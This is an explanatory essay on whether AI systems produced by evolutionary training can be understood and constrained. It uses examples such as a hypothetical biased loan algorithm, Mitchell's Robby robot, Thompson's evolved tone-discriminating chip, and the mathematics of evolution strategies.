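# Evolutionary training of AI: can evolved systems be understood and constrained without knowing their internals?

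## Evolutionary training and the dispute over it

Evolutionary training produces a program or a neural network by trial and selection. A computer starts with many candidates, varies them at random, scores each one and builds the next batch from those that scored well. It repeats this until the scores stop rising or the budget runs out. Any search of this kind is an evolutionary algorithm. The scoring rule is the objective function. People who work on evolution usually call it the fitness function, and people who work on reinforcement learning, where a system learns from scores for its own behaviour, call it the reward.

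No engineer designs an evolved system part by part, and this has led to a dispute about safety. One side argues that evolved systems are opaque and therefore hard to limit. On this view, anyone can read out their internals (the weights, code or circuits, and the computation these carry out), but nobody can explain them in terms a person can reason with. The other side replies that the objective function matters more than the internals, and that most of what people need to know is what selection rewarded.

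In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom and the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky describe a case that both sides have to address. An imaginary bank uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm never sees an applicant's race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily, and when someone submits applications from ten real people whom a separate panel of human judges considers equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

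How far an investigation gets depends on how the bank made the algorithm. If it is a decision tree (a chain of explicit questions) or a Bayesian network (a diagram of which facts make which others more likely), an auditor may be able to read through it and find that it uses addresses to mark down people who were born or once lived in very poor areas. But if it is a complicated neural network or the product of directed evolution, Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it may be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, it sorts applicants by race.

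The ten applications are a black-box test, which looks only at inputs and outputs. Such a test can be quite powerful. If five of the ten applicants are black, an algorithm that picked five applicants at random would produce exactly that split once in 252 draws, so the pattern is very probably real, though its cause remains unknown.

### How a genetic algorithm works

The "genetic algorithm" in the bank's case is the classic form of evolutionary training. Its candidates are strings of symbols, and the program copies, recombines and mutates them:

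1. Population. The program generates a set of random strings, each standing for one possible solution.
2. Scoring. The objective function gives every string a number.
3. Selection. Strings with high scores become parents; strings with low scores leave few offspring or none.
4. Crossover. The program cuts two parents at the same random place and swaps their tails, which makes two children.
5. Mutation. Each symbol in a child has a small chance of changing.

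The children replace the old population, and the program goes back to scoring.

In a toy example, there are four six-bit strings, and each string's score is the number of ones it contains. Real work would need far more strings. The two highest-scoring strings become parents and mate twice.

The starting strings are 100100, 010000, 110001 and 001101, with scores of 2, 1, 3 and 3. The two strings with the highest scores, 110001 and 001101, become the parents. A cut after the third bit gives 110101 and 001001, and a cut after the first bit gives 101101 and 010001. Mutation then flips the fifth bit of 001001, giving 001011, and the second bit of 010001, giving 000001.

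In the new population, 110101 and 101101 score highest, with 4 each. A cut after the second place produces the children 111101 and 100101. A cut after the fourth place produces two more children, which are copies of the parents because both parents end in 01. One mutation, again at the fifth bit, turns 100101 into 100111.

| Generation | Candidates, with scores | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100100 (2), 010000 (1), 110001 (3), 001101 (3) | 2.25 |
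| 1 | 110101 (4), 001011 (3), 101101 (4), 000001 (1) | 3.00 |
| 2 | 111101 (5), 100111 (4), 110101 (4), 101101 (4) | 4.25 |

If the next draw pairs 111101 with 100111 and the cut falls after the third or fourth place, one child will be 111111, the best possible string. A computer could have tried all 64 six-bit strings, but there are about 10^30 hundred-bit strings, too many to try.

No starting string had a one in the fifth position, so crossover alone could not have produced one. Mutation introduced it in generation 1, but selection discarded it because the string containing it scored only 3. It appeared again in the next generation and survived. Because selection acts on whole candidates, it can discard a useful part along with a poor string or keep a useless part in a good one, and the procedure does not record why any part was kept.

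The procedure also doesn't require any information about what the strings represent. Toffoli (1999), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, stresses that the interpretation of a string lies entirely in the external fitness function. The same loop would run unchanged if the six bits switched on six rules in a loan-screening program.

The toy problem is misleading in one respect, because its objective function completely describes the winner, so anyone who reads the function knows what evolution will produce. Toffoli asks what it would take to evolve a camera. In theory, the function need only state what a camera should do, but a half-built camera takes no pictures, so such a function gives evolution no partial progress to select for. The engineer has to reward intermediate steps in a suitable order and screen out objects that look like cameras but don't quite work. The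 finished function therefore contains a good deal of knowledge about what cameras look like and how to build them. This supports both sides of the dispute. Whoever writes such a function knows a lot about what is likely to evolve, but the function is no longer a plain statement of purpose, and each hint in it gives candidates another way to score.

### Other forms of evolution, and gradient descent

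Genetic programming runs the same loop on programs. Each candidate is a piece of code, often a tree of operations, and crossover swaps branches between trees. In evolved neural networks, each candidate is a network, and mutation changes its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next. Some versions also change the wiring. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) mentions mutation-only genetic algorithms that handled networks of up to about four million weights. Evolution strategies (ES) add random noise to a system's numbers, then shift the numbers in the directions that scored well.

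The usual way to train a neural network is gradient descent, which involves no population. It computes how each weight affects the error and changes every weight accordingly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) contrasts backpropagation, which computes these effects as exact derivatives, with evolution strategies (ES), which need only forward passes (runs of the model on some input). Gradient descent gets much more information out of each run, but it needs a score that can be differentiated with respect to the weights. Evolution can use any score, including one from a program that returns only "pass" or "fail".

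### Where AI developers use evolution now

The most visible use is program search with language models, and the best-known system is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a coding agent that runs on the company's Gemini models. It keeps a population of programs, asks language models to suggest changes, scores the results automatically and feeds the best programs into later rounds. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that all of this takes place while the language model is in use, with no training on the problem at hand, so the model itself does not change.

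Sometimes the evolved program is itself a search algorithm. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes using AlphaEvolve mainly to evolve programs that search for a mathematical object, rather than to evolve the object directly. It also lists three open-source systems that followed, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another, and lists FunSearch (2024) among the pioneers. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), persistent language-model agents design and run experiments as part of the search.

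Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* that every Google Cloud customer could use AlphaEvolve as of July 2026. The customer supplies a baseline algorithm and a set of goals, and AlphaEvolve searches for improvements. Beyer calls the output human-readable. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and readable code can still be hard to follow, but it counts against the idea that evolution always produces something illegible. The output is probably readable because the mutations come from a model that learned to write code from human examples, so the evidence doesn't carry over to a genetic algorithm that randomly flips bits.

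AlphaEvolve has also played a small part in making language models. Garattoni reports in *Nova IA do Google é capaz de criar e aperfeiçoar algoritmos* that, according to Google, it freed 0.7% of the company's computing capacity and sped up the training of new Gemini versions by 1%.

ES can be applied more directly to language models through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular task. Qiu and colleagues used ES to fine-tune all the weights of models with up to eight billion weights. They used a population of only 30, while earlier work had used 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. ES raised the score of a Qwen model with three billion weights from 10.0% correct to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning run reached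 32.5%. On the smallest Llama model, ES did only slightly better than reinforcement learning, with 16.8% against 14.5%.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) gives reason for some caution about this result. It reports that models lose earlier abilities as ES training goes on, and argues that Qiu and colleagues did most of their study on one dataset and did not analyse such degradation thoroughly. ES at this scale also looks rather unlike breeding from the best. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that every noisy copy can score worse than its parent while the parent still improves from step to step.

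Developers also use evolutionary search for model merging, where it chooses how to blend the weights of existing models into a new one. Qiu and colleagues list model merging among the popular ways of combining evolution with language models.

Gradient descent is still the main way to train leading language models. ES fine-tuning starts from a model that gradient descent has already trained, and Qiu and colleagues call reinforcement learning the predominant choice even for fine-tuning. *ESSAM* (2026), which proposes a new kind of ES, describes reinforcement learning as a key step in training leading models. Standard forms of reinforcement learning also change the weights by gradient descent, using a gradient estimated from scored answers. This account is based on published research, because developers disclose little about how they train their newest models. If that research is representative,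 arguments about evolved systems apply to today's leading language models mostly by analogy, and whether the analogy holds is part of the dispute.

### What "understand" and "constrain" can mean

A good deal of the disagreement comes from two verbs that people use loosely.

Understanding a system can mean being able to predict its behaviour, such as whether it will reject a given application. It can also mean explaining the behaviour by its purpose, the result that the behaviour serves, or by its mechanism, the steps inside the system that lead from input to output. In practice, people can have one kind of understanding without another. After the black-box test, the people in the bank's case can make a reasonable prediction about the next pair of matched applicants, but they can't explain the system's decisions by its mechanism.

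Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, is nearly the reverse case, because its programmers wrote the mechanism themselves. They still could not predict its move in a given position, since that would have required playing as well as it did. But they could predict from its purpose, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain, that its moves would tend to steer the game toward a win.

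A system also need not represent its own purpose. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of a toaster, whose purpose exists in the designer's mind. No part of the toaster represents that purpose, and a cloth in the slot may catch fire. Deep Blue, by contrast, computes which moves lead toward a win. Whether an evolved system is more like the toaster or Deep Blue is an open question.

"Constrain" also has several meanings. It can mean limiting a system's actions, as when the bank lets the algorithm recommend but leaves final approval to a loan officer. It can mean shaping the system's goals, for instance by adding a penalty to the objective function for unequal treatment of matched applicants. In the most demanding sense, it means guaranteeing a property, such as by showing that the answer will not depend on race for any possible application, including kinds that nobody has tried. The bank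 confused these senses when it restricted what the algorithm could read and assumed that this guaranteed what the algorithm would do.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubt that anyone could check that an AI working across many fields would behave safely in every situation. They argue that people would instead have to verify what the system is trying to do. They compare the designer to an engineer who has no idea how his aeroplane will fly, or whether it will flap its wings, but assures everyone that it is very safe. Such an assurance can be sound, they think, but only if there is some way to distinguish it from wishful thinking.

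### The two arguments, premise by premise

The best-known source for the worry about evolved systems is Yudkowsky's book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). It criticizes neural networks and evolutionary programming for different reasons. Yudkowsky calls neural networks "opaque" because their users have no idea how the network reaches its decisions, though people often remember the chapter as saying this about evolution. He objects to evolutionary programming, by which he means the evolution of code, because it "does not precisely preserve the optimization target in the generated code". The code usually does what its makers asked for in the circumstances they tested, but it may also do something else.

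His standard is also unusually strict. He has in mind an AI that rewrites itself repeatedly and must keep exactly the same target through every rewrite, since a small slip in each round could add up. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) already contains this idea. Its list of ways to wipe out the human species includes directed evolution, as an example of a process that keeps no "invariant optimization target".

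Put the two charges together and the opacity argument runs as follows:

1. Evolution keeps candidates for their scores and for nothing else, so nothing in the process favours internals that a person can follow.
2. Evolved systems are therefore usually opaque.
3. A good score shows only that a system did well in the situations where training scored it. Elsewhere it may do something different.
4. To limit a system reliably in those other situations, people need to understand its mechanism.
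5. So evolved systems are hard to limit reliably.

The reply has no single canonical text. Pieces of it turn up in several places. The Deep Blue example has the right shape, and Toffoli comes close when he writes that a client pays an engineering studio for the correlation between the product and the client's stated needs. Assembled, the objective-first argument looks like this:

1. An evolved system exists because it and its ancestors scored well on an objective function.
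2. People know that function, since they wrote it.
3. What selection rewarded predicts what the system will do, in training and afterwards, better than a study of its internals does.
4. People who can predict what a system will do can limit it without knowing how it works.
5. So, for the purpose of limiting a system, knowing its objective function matters more than understanding its internals.

The arguments conflict at their third and fourth premises. If a system's behaviour outside training follows from what selection rewarded, the opacity argument is much weaker, because the system would rarely behave unexpectedly in untested situations. If it doesn't, the objective function describes little beyond the system's training history. The fourth premises conflict less than they seem. Yudkowsky asks for a guarantee, while requiring a loan officer's signature limits what an algorithm can do, whatever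 happens inside it. Someone could consistently hold that no one can guarantee anything about an evolved system but that people can still limit it well enough for a given job.

The bank's algorithm partly supports both sides. Suppose the bank evolved it by scoring candidate programs on how well they predicted repayment in its old records. An auditor could foresee trouble without examining the program, because this scoring rewards the use of any field that helps predict repayment, and a childhood address in a poor area may well be one. But the auditor would have to look inside the program or run many more tests to know that it uses the address, and not the applicant's first name or some combination of forty other fields.

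## Why an evolved system can be hard to understand

Selection rewards only scores, but it could still produce understandable systems much of the time. The opacity argument therefore can't establish how often evolved systems are hard to understand, which can only be settled by looking inside them.

People who have tried to understand evolved systems have often been discouraged. In Discover's *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, Inman Harvey, a researcher on artificial evolution, says of evolved robots that "you can't analyze how they work". Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) quotes Bird and Layzell, who found it difficult to clarify how their evolved oscillators (circuits that produce a regular pulse) worked. Neither remark includes a reason for the difficulty. It may come from evolution itself, in which case every evolved system will have it, or from the way particular experiments were set up,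 which researchers can change.

### Understanding as answering what-if questions

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen (2013), in *Understanding non-modular functionality*, propose a fairly exact account of why evolved systems can be hard to understand. They treat understanding as an ability, not a feeling. Someone understands a system if they can correctly work out what would happen if something about it were different. This builds on the work of the philosopher of science James Woodward, who holds that an explanation shows what depends on what, so people can use it to work out what would happen if they intervened. For example, a mechanic who understands a car can say what will happen if the brake fluid leaks out, including that the radio will keep playing.

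As the remark about the radio shows, a person can answer what-if questions about a system only if a change in one place doesn't set off untraceable changes everywhere else. A system with this property is modular, and Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen argue that nobody can understand a system that isn't modular at any level of description. Herbert Simon made a similar claim in 1962, that a finite mind can only understand systems that are nearly decomposable, meaning that the behaviour of the whole depends more on what each part is like than on how the parts interact.

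People have limited memory, so a system is much easier for them to understand when its parts form groups that interact only as groups. If any of 100 parts may affect any other, an investigator has 4,950 pairs to check. If the parts instead form ten such groups of ten, there are 45 pairs inside each group and 45 pairs of groups, or 495 in all, and the investigator can take the groups one at a time.

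Scientists who study brains and cells usually rely on this kind of structure. They split a behaviour into simpler operations and the system into physical parts, then try to match the operations to the parts. If the match fails, they change how they split the behaviour or the system and try again. With a tangled system, there may be no way to split the two so that they match.

### Robby and the cans

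Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen test their account on Robby, a simulated robot that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell devised to show how genetic algorithms work. Robby moves around a ten-by-ten grid and collects soda cans scattered at random. It sees only the square it is on and the four squares next to it, and it has no memory. On each turn it can move one step in any of the four directions, move at random, try to pick up a can, or do nothing.

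Each of the five visible squares is empty, holds a can or is a wall, so there are 3^5 = 243 possible situations. Robby's "genome" is a string of 243 digits, one for each situation, and each digit stands for one of the seven actions. This makes Robby easy to inspect, because anyone can look up what it will do in any situation. But there are 7^243 possible genomes, or about 10^205, which is too many to find a good one by trying them all.

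Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen re-ran Mitchell's simulation. After about 800 generations, the best evolved strategies began to outscore a sensible strategy that a human had programmed, and the final scores were 480 and 420. Yet the evolved robot sometimes did something that looked foolish: it stood on a square with a can and walked away without picking it up.

The can served as a marker. Suppose three cans lie in a row and Robby arrives at the middle one. If it picks that can up and goes west for the next, the third can is two squares away and out of sight, and Robby doesn't remember seeing it. If it leaves the middle can and goes west first, it can still see the middle can, and when it returns there it can see the third.

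An invented example with two of Robby's rules shows why this is hard to analyze piece by piece. One rule applies when Robby stands on a can with cans to the west and east, and the other when it stands on an empty square with a can only to the east. The remaining rules stay fixed. Robby goes west from an empty square between two cans, and in the other situations along the row it picks up the can it is standing on. The table gives the number of cans Robby collects before it loses sight of the row.

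| Rule for the middle can | Second rule: go east | Second rule: go west |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it and go west | 3 | 1 |
| Pick it up at once | 2 | 2 |

Leaving the middle can in place gains Robby one can if his second rule is to go east and loses him one if it is to go west. So whether leaving the can is good depends on the second rule. The real genome has 243 such rules, and the value of each may depend on many of the others.

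The best robot of the 1,500th generation had a second habit, which Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen call the vacuum cleaner. When much of the grid was already clear, it followed the walls, turned inward when it saw a can, used markers to clean up the area and went back to the south wall. Neither habit has its own gene or group of genes. Selection could use any gene for any purpose, so the two habits share genes, and changing one habit also disturbs the other. Even the marker habit turned out to be a collection of slightly different tricks that evolved separately for different surroundings.

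Its success also depended on the grid, and the robot's average score collapsed when Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen added a few extra walls at random. They don't report how the human-designed strategy performed with the same walls, so it is hard to tell how much of this fragility comes from evolution and how much from training on a single kind of grid.

People could disagree about how opaque Robby is. The two philosophers describe its habits, say what each is for and explain why each works. Someone who knew that Robby steers by the walls could have guessed that new walls would cause trouble. But nobody can, unaided, predict the effect of editing Robby or say how much a given habit contributes to the score. In the terms of the bank's case, people have a decent explanation by purpose and some ability to predict, but their explanation by mechanism goes no further than a table of 243 entries.

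### The chip that told two tones apart

Robby operates in a simulation whose rules its makers wrote. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the best-known physical case. Thompson evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of many small cells whose functions and connections a computer can reset. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at five volts for one and at zero for the other.

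An engineer would normally use a clock to time the incoming wave, but Thompson allowed no clock and no parts outside the chip. The circuit had to fit in a corner of ten by ten cells, each of which reacts within a few nanoseconds, around 100,000 times faster than the waves the circuit had to time. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured the corner. The computer loaded all 50 candidates onto the real chip in turn, played each one ten half-second bursts of tone and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. After two to three weeks and about 4,100 generations, the best circuit told the tones apart without visible error.

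Thompson then looked for the parts the circuit needed. He first discarded everything with no path to the output, which left about half of the cells and wires. Then he had a program clamp cells to a constant value, one at a time, and keep each clamp that did no harm. This left a working core of 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path by which they could affect the output, yet clamping them made the circuit worse.

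This result is well known, but it has changed in retelling. According to Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), the circuit used 37 cells, five of them were cut off from the rest, and the chip could no longer tell the tones apart if the researcher disabled any one of the five. The article suggests magnetic flux as the likely cause. In Thompson's account, clamping an unconnected cell in the top left corner had only a small effect, such as stray pulses or a slight delay, but clamping one cell at the bottom right did severe damage. Thompson offered interaction through the power-supply wiring and electromagnetic coupling as possible causes, without choosing between them.

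The popular story also says that the circuit did not work reliably on other chips of the same type. This is roughly right, since later tests found that it performed worse on other, nominally identical chips. In the 1996 paper, Thompson raised this as a likely problem but tested a milder change, moving the final population to another region of the same chip. The formerly best circuit lost about 7% of its score there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 further generations restored perfect performance.

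The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. It worked perfectly across the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, but when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output began to flicker for one of the two tones. It still worked for many frequencies that had not been used in its evolution, giving a steady five volts for everything he tried above about 4.5 kHz and a steady zero below about 1.6 kHz.

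Later analysis explained much of this. The unconnected cells sit on or next to the paths of signals whose timing is critical, and changing the delays of those signals in a simulation has much the same effect as interfering with the cells. How the circuit measures how long its input stays high is still unexplained. Its activity stops within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, and the analysts could detect none until the input dropped again. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, the output correctly indicates how long the input was high. Something must store the duration, and the best guess was a slow build-up of charge somewhere in the chip.

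Despite that gap, the analysts could assess whether the circuit might work for months and then suddenly fail, which a user would care about. They judged this very unlikely because every high input resets the whole circuit to the same fixed state. So partial understanding can be enough for a particular purpose if it covers what is relevant to that purpose.

The circuit depends on one chip because Thompson deliberately left out the restrictions that human designers impose, a choice that has little to do with evolution. He wanted to let evolution use whatever the silicon could do. Thompson points out that human designers break a circuit into parts, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher and higher levels. This is more or less Simon's near-decomposability, used as a working method. A clock is one of the restrictions. It gives every cell time to settle before its neighbours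 read it, and so hides the physical differences between chips.

A hand-made circuit without a clock has the same weakness. Before evolving unclocked circuits on a modern chip, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021, *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*) built a simple oscillator by hand and loaded it onto four nominally identical chips. It ran at 9.503, 9.912, 9.538 and 9.365 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. Evolution had no part in that circuit, so the spread comes from differences between the chips.

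### Code that does nothing

Most of the hundred cells on the tone chip turned out to be idle. Genetic programming has a similar problem, made worse because its programs can grow. Over many generations, they tend to fill up with code that has no effect on the result. Researchers call such code introns, after the stretches of genetic material that a cell cuts out before it makes a protein. Program growth without a matching rise in score is called bloat. An intron can be obvious, such as adding y − y to a result, or hard to notice, such as a branch whose condition is never true.

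One common explanation is that introns protect working code. If a program has ten operations and all of them matter, every crossover cut damages something. If the same ten operations sit among thirty idle ones, three in four cuts fall on idle code and the child still works. The idle code doesn't raise the program's own score, but more of its offspring survive. Idle code may also accumulate because, for almost any behaviour, there are many more long programs that produce it than short ones.

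Thompson suspects that a related pressure kept his core small, at 32 cells. Genetic algorithms like his tend to drift toward candidates that mutations seldom harm. His strings had a fixed length and so could not take on padding, which meant the way to become less vulnerable was to rely on fewer cells. The same pressure can therefore make one evolved system compact and another bloated, depending on how the experimenter encodes the candidates.

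Bloat is the easiest cause of opacity to treat. An engineer can delete a piece of code, run the tests again and keep the deletion if the score holds, much as Thompson did with his clamps. But this only shows that the code is idle in the situations tested. Suppose the bank's evolved program contains a branch for applicants older than 110. The branch would never run on the bank's old records, so selection never acted on what it does, and it might do anything when someone mistypes a date of birth. Damn Interesting mentions a similar worry about a dormant "gene" in a medical or flight-control system. Deleting such code is a safety measure as well as a way to shorten the program.

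Pruning does not help with Robby, however. In a robot whose genes all serve several purposes, there may be little to remove.

### Modularity can evolve

Robby and the tone circuit also both evolved for one unchanging task. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen concede that this matters. When the task and surroundings stay the same, selection favours solutions that rely on those surroundings as heavily as possible. When parts of the task keep changing, a system does better if it can change one of its own parts without changing the others.

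*Evolution of Modularity*, an online summary of a chapter in Uri Alon's textbook on biological circuits, describes how Nadav Kashtan and Alon tested this with simulated logic circuits. Circuits that evolved toward a single fixed function came out highly non-modular. In other runs, Kashtan and Alon replaced one or two parts of the goal every 20 generations and kept the rest. For example, the first goal might be to answer yes if a differs from b *and* c differs from d, and the second to answer yes if a differs from b *or* c differs from d. Both goals need the same two comparisons, so a circuit with a separate unit for each comparison can switch goals by changing how it joins them, while a non-modular circuit may need rewiring throughout.

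The circuits that evolved under changing goals were modular, and their structure reflected the structure of the goals. They also reached the same performance much faster than circuits evolved under a fixed goal, even though they had to change their behaviour every 20 generations. The procedure was the same in both conditions and only the goals differed, so these results are strong evidence that evolution does not by itself produce tangled circuits.

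The summary extends the idea to living things, based on what it calls qualitative evidence. Bacteria have to pursue different chemicals in different places, and they have separate components for sensing, processing and movement. The ribosome, which builds proteins, has had nearly the same job throughout its history, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own.

In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson instead kept the task fixed and penalized each evolving neural network for its connections. The networks became much more modular than those selected for performance alone. Under such a penalty, a link between two parts of a network survives only if it raises the score by more than the penalty lowers it.

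Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018), in *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?*, found that tidy designs don't always win, even when conditions are right for them. They used a third model, devised by the biologists Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, in which each candidate is a network of ten genes that switch one another on and off. The objective function randomly disturbs a target pattern of activity and scores how well the network restores it. The networks evolve for 500 generations with one target and then for 1,500 more with two. The two targets agree on the first five genes and are opposite on the other five, so the natural solution has two modules of five genes each.

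Modular networks appeared but did not become dominant. Qin and colleagues measured modularity with a score called Q, which compares the share of links that fall inside modules with the share expected by chance. Across 40 runs, the fittest of the most modular networks had an average Q of 0.50 and an average fitness of 0.9482. The least modular of the fittest networks had an average Q of 0.17 and a slightly higher average fitness, 0.9502. In a harder version with 15 genes, seven targets and 35,000 generations, the less modular networks were again fitter, by a wider margin.

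Qin and colleagues took the 40 fit but tangled networks and removed every link between the two modules by hand. This raised fitness in 24 of them. The algorithm had not found these better networks, although they were only a few deletions away and mutation in this model favored such deletions. The researchers could explain this only in part. They suspect that random variation in the scores was responsible, because each generation faced newly disturbed patterns and a small improvement could look like a loss. Yet when they kept the disturbed patterns fixed, modularity evolved less often.

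The selection procedure also mattered. Copying the ten best networks unchanged into each new generation lowered the final Q from 0.34 to 0.27. This setting is common, and few people would think of it as affecting legibility.

In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, conditions that rewarded modularity didn't guarantee it. Removing the tangled links raised the score in 24 of the 40 networks, so an engineer who checks an evolved system for needless links may be able to make it both simpler and better. But the networks had ten genes each, and Qin and colleagues themselves doubt that the model is a good test bed, so it would be a mistake to draw a general law from the results.

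Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen warn that even when evolution divides a job among modules, there is no reason to expect the modules a programmer would have chosen. Different runs of the same algorithm can also produce different solutions, so understanding one may help little in understanding the next.

### Evolved programs that people can read

Some evolved systems are readable from the start. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues, 2024) reviews work in which evolution produces decision trees, rule sets and other symbolic models. If a genetic programming run on the planets' distances (a) and orbital periods returned √(a·a·a), a physicist would recognise Kepler's third law. Since evolution can use any score, experimenters can include simplicity in the objective function. A single run can also search for several good compromises between accuracy and simplicity,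 from which a person can choose.

Readable components are probably necessary for a readable program, but they are sufficient only when they are few or interact weakly. Each of Robby's 243 components is a simple instruction, yet the strategy is not visible in any of them. This is a problem for Zhou and colleagues' argument that building candidates from interpretable components can guarantee an interpretable result. They acknowledge that a genetic program with very many instructions, or a very deep decision tree, is hard to understand because of its size.

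Readable evolved programs for simple problems don't show that evolved systems for harder problems will be readable too. Zhou and colleagues observe that a simple model is enough for a simple problem, while some problems need a complex model for an accurate answer. A bank could insist on a rule with five conditions and accept some loss of accuracy. But no formula that fits on a page is likely to be good enough for a problem as complicated as ordinary conversation, however the formula was produced.

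### A person with a computer

Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen themselves suggest another way that understanding could still be possible. If understanding consists in answering what-if questions correctly, a person does not have to answer them alone. A person and a computer together may understand what the person alone cannot, even if the person never feels that they understand it.

This works rather well for Robby. A single gene can be changed in 243 × 6 = 1,458 ways, and a computer can simulate them all. Two genes can be changed in about a million ways, and three in about 510 million. With the pair, a researcher can therefore answer any particular question and survey all the small changes, but a complete survey soon becomes impractical as more genes are changed at once.

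Even with a simulation, someone still has to think of what to test, such as adding walls to the grid. People who understand a mechanism can often tell which questions are worth asking, and this is much of why understanding is useful for safety. A simulation's results are also only as good as its model of the system and its surroundings. When the later analysts simulated the tone circuit, the simulation never reproduced the circuit's behaviour, and neither did a copy built from separate chips. Whatever stores the length of the pulse was a property of the original hardware that neither version included, so the analysts had to experiment on the real chip.

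### Three sources of opacity

The difficult cases share three features to varying degrees: the task stays fixed, complexity is not penalized, and candidates may exploit anything in their surroundings that raises their score. The evidence is strongest for the fixed task, because Kashtan and Alon changed only the goals. It is also good for the lack of a penalty on complexity, though the results of Qin and colleagues show that selection can miss a simpler design even when that design would score higher. The free use of surroundings accounts for the strangest behaviour of the tone circuit, but this dependence can be reduced. When later runs continued the evolution on five chips under different extreme conditions, a fair degree of robustness evolved in four cases out of five, although greater robustness does not by itself make a circuit easier to explain.

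An evolutionary algorithm doesn't need any of these features. The second premise of the opacity argument, that evolved systems are usually opaque, is therefore too broad as a claim about evolution. It is more plausible as a claim about what developers will do if nobody asks them for legibility, because each remedy has a drawback. Developers can vary a goal piece by piece only if they know what its pieces are, and for many hard tasks nobody does. A penalty for complexity can lower the score. Restricting how the hardware could be used would have ruled out a circuit that Thompson estimates takes up much less silicon than a human design for the same job. Dropping the fixed target altogether may also produce tidier internals, as it seems to have done in networks that people bred for their pictures on the website Picbreeder.

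If the bank evolved its algorithm on old repayment records, the algorithm had all three features: its task never changed, extra complexity did not lower its score, and it could use any pattern in the records. The bank could have changed this before the first generation, for instance by lowering each candidate's score for every field it read. An auditor might then have had six fields to examine instead of forty.

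## Whether evolved systems are harder to understand than gradient-trained ones

Replacing the bank's evolved algorithm with a neural network trained by gradient descent might not help the auditor, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky consider complicated neural networks just as hard to trace. Opacity is an objection to evolution in particular only if gradient descent produces systems that are easier to understand.

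Neither evolution nor gradient descent rewards internals that a person can follow, so the argument's first premise, that evolution selects only for scores, doesn't show that evolved systems are harder to understand. Any difference would have to come from the routes the two methods take through the space of possible networks. People can compare the methods on neural networks, which they can train either way, but not on a string of digits like Robby's genome, because the score has no gradient with respect to a digit.

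### What an evolution strategy computes

Evolution strategies (ES) are the form of evolution closest to gradient descent. The program keeps one current set of weights, θ, and in each round makes N noisy copies of it. Copy number i has the weights θ + σεᵢ. Here εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one per weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The program runs each copy, records its reward Rᵢ and updates the weights:

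g = (R₁ε₁ + R₂ε₂ + … + R_Nε_N) / (Nσ)

new θ = θ + αg

The step size is α. The update moves θ in the direction of each copy's noise, in proportion to that copy's reward, or in the opposite direction if the reward is negative.

With a single weight x, the reward R = −(x − 3)² is highest at x = 3. The program starts at x = 0 with σ = 0.1 and draws ε = +1 and ε = −1, so the noise puts its two copies at x = 0.1 and x = −0.1. They earn −(2.9)² = −8.41 and −(3.1)² = −9.61. The estimate is g = (−8.41 + 9.61) / (2 × 0.1) = 6. This matches the exact gradient, −2(x − 3), which is 6 at x = 0, although the program never differentiated R. With α = 0.1, the weight moves to 0.6, toward the peak.

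The two draws in this example are opposite, so their errors cancel. A program that drew only +0.1 would have computed −8.41 / 0.1 = −84.1 and moved the wrong way, and one that drew only −0.1 would have computed 96.1. A finite-difference estimate, the textbook way to measure a slope, first subtracts the reward at the starting point, here −9. It gets 5.9 from one draw and 6.1 from the other. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) gives a short proof that the gap between the two estimates vanishes as the population grows, because the gap is proportional to the starting reward times the average of the noise, which approaches zero.

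With random draws, the average value of g is the slope of a smoothed objective, which is the average reward of all the noisy copies around θ (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*). Moving θ changes only how likely the program is to draw each set of weights, not the reward that set earns. For a bell curve, this likelihood changes at the relative rate ε/σ, so the smoothed reward changes at a rate equal to the average of Rε/σ, which is what g estimates. In the example, smoothing lowers the whole curve by 0.01 and leaves its slope unchanged. With a more irregular reward, the smoothed slope and the true slope can point in different directions.

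### Small mutations and large ones

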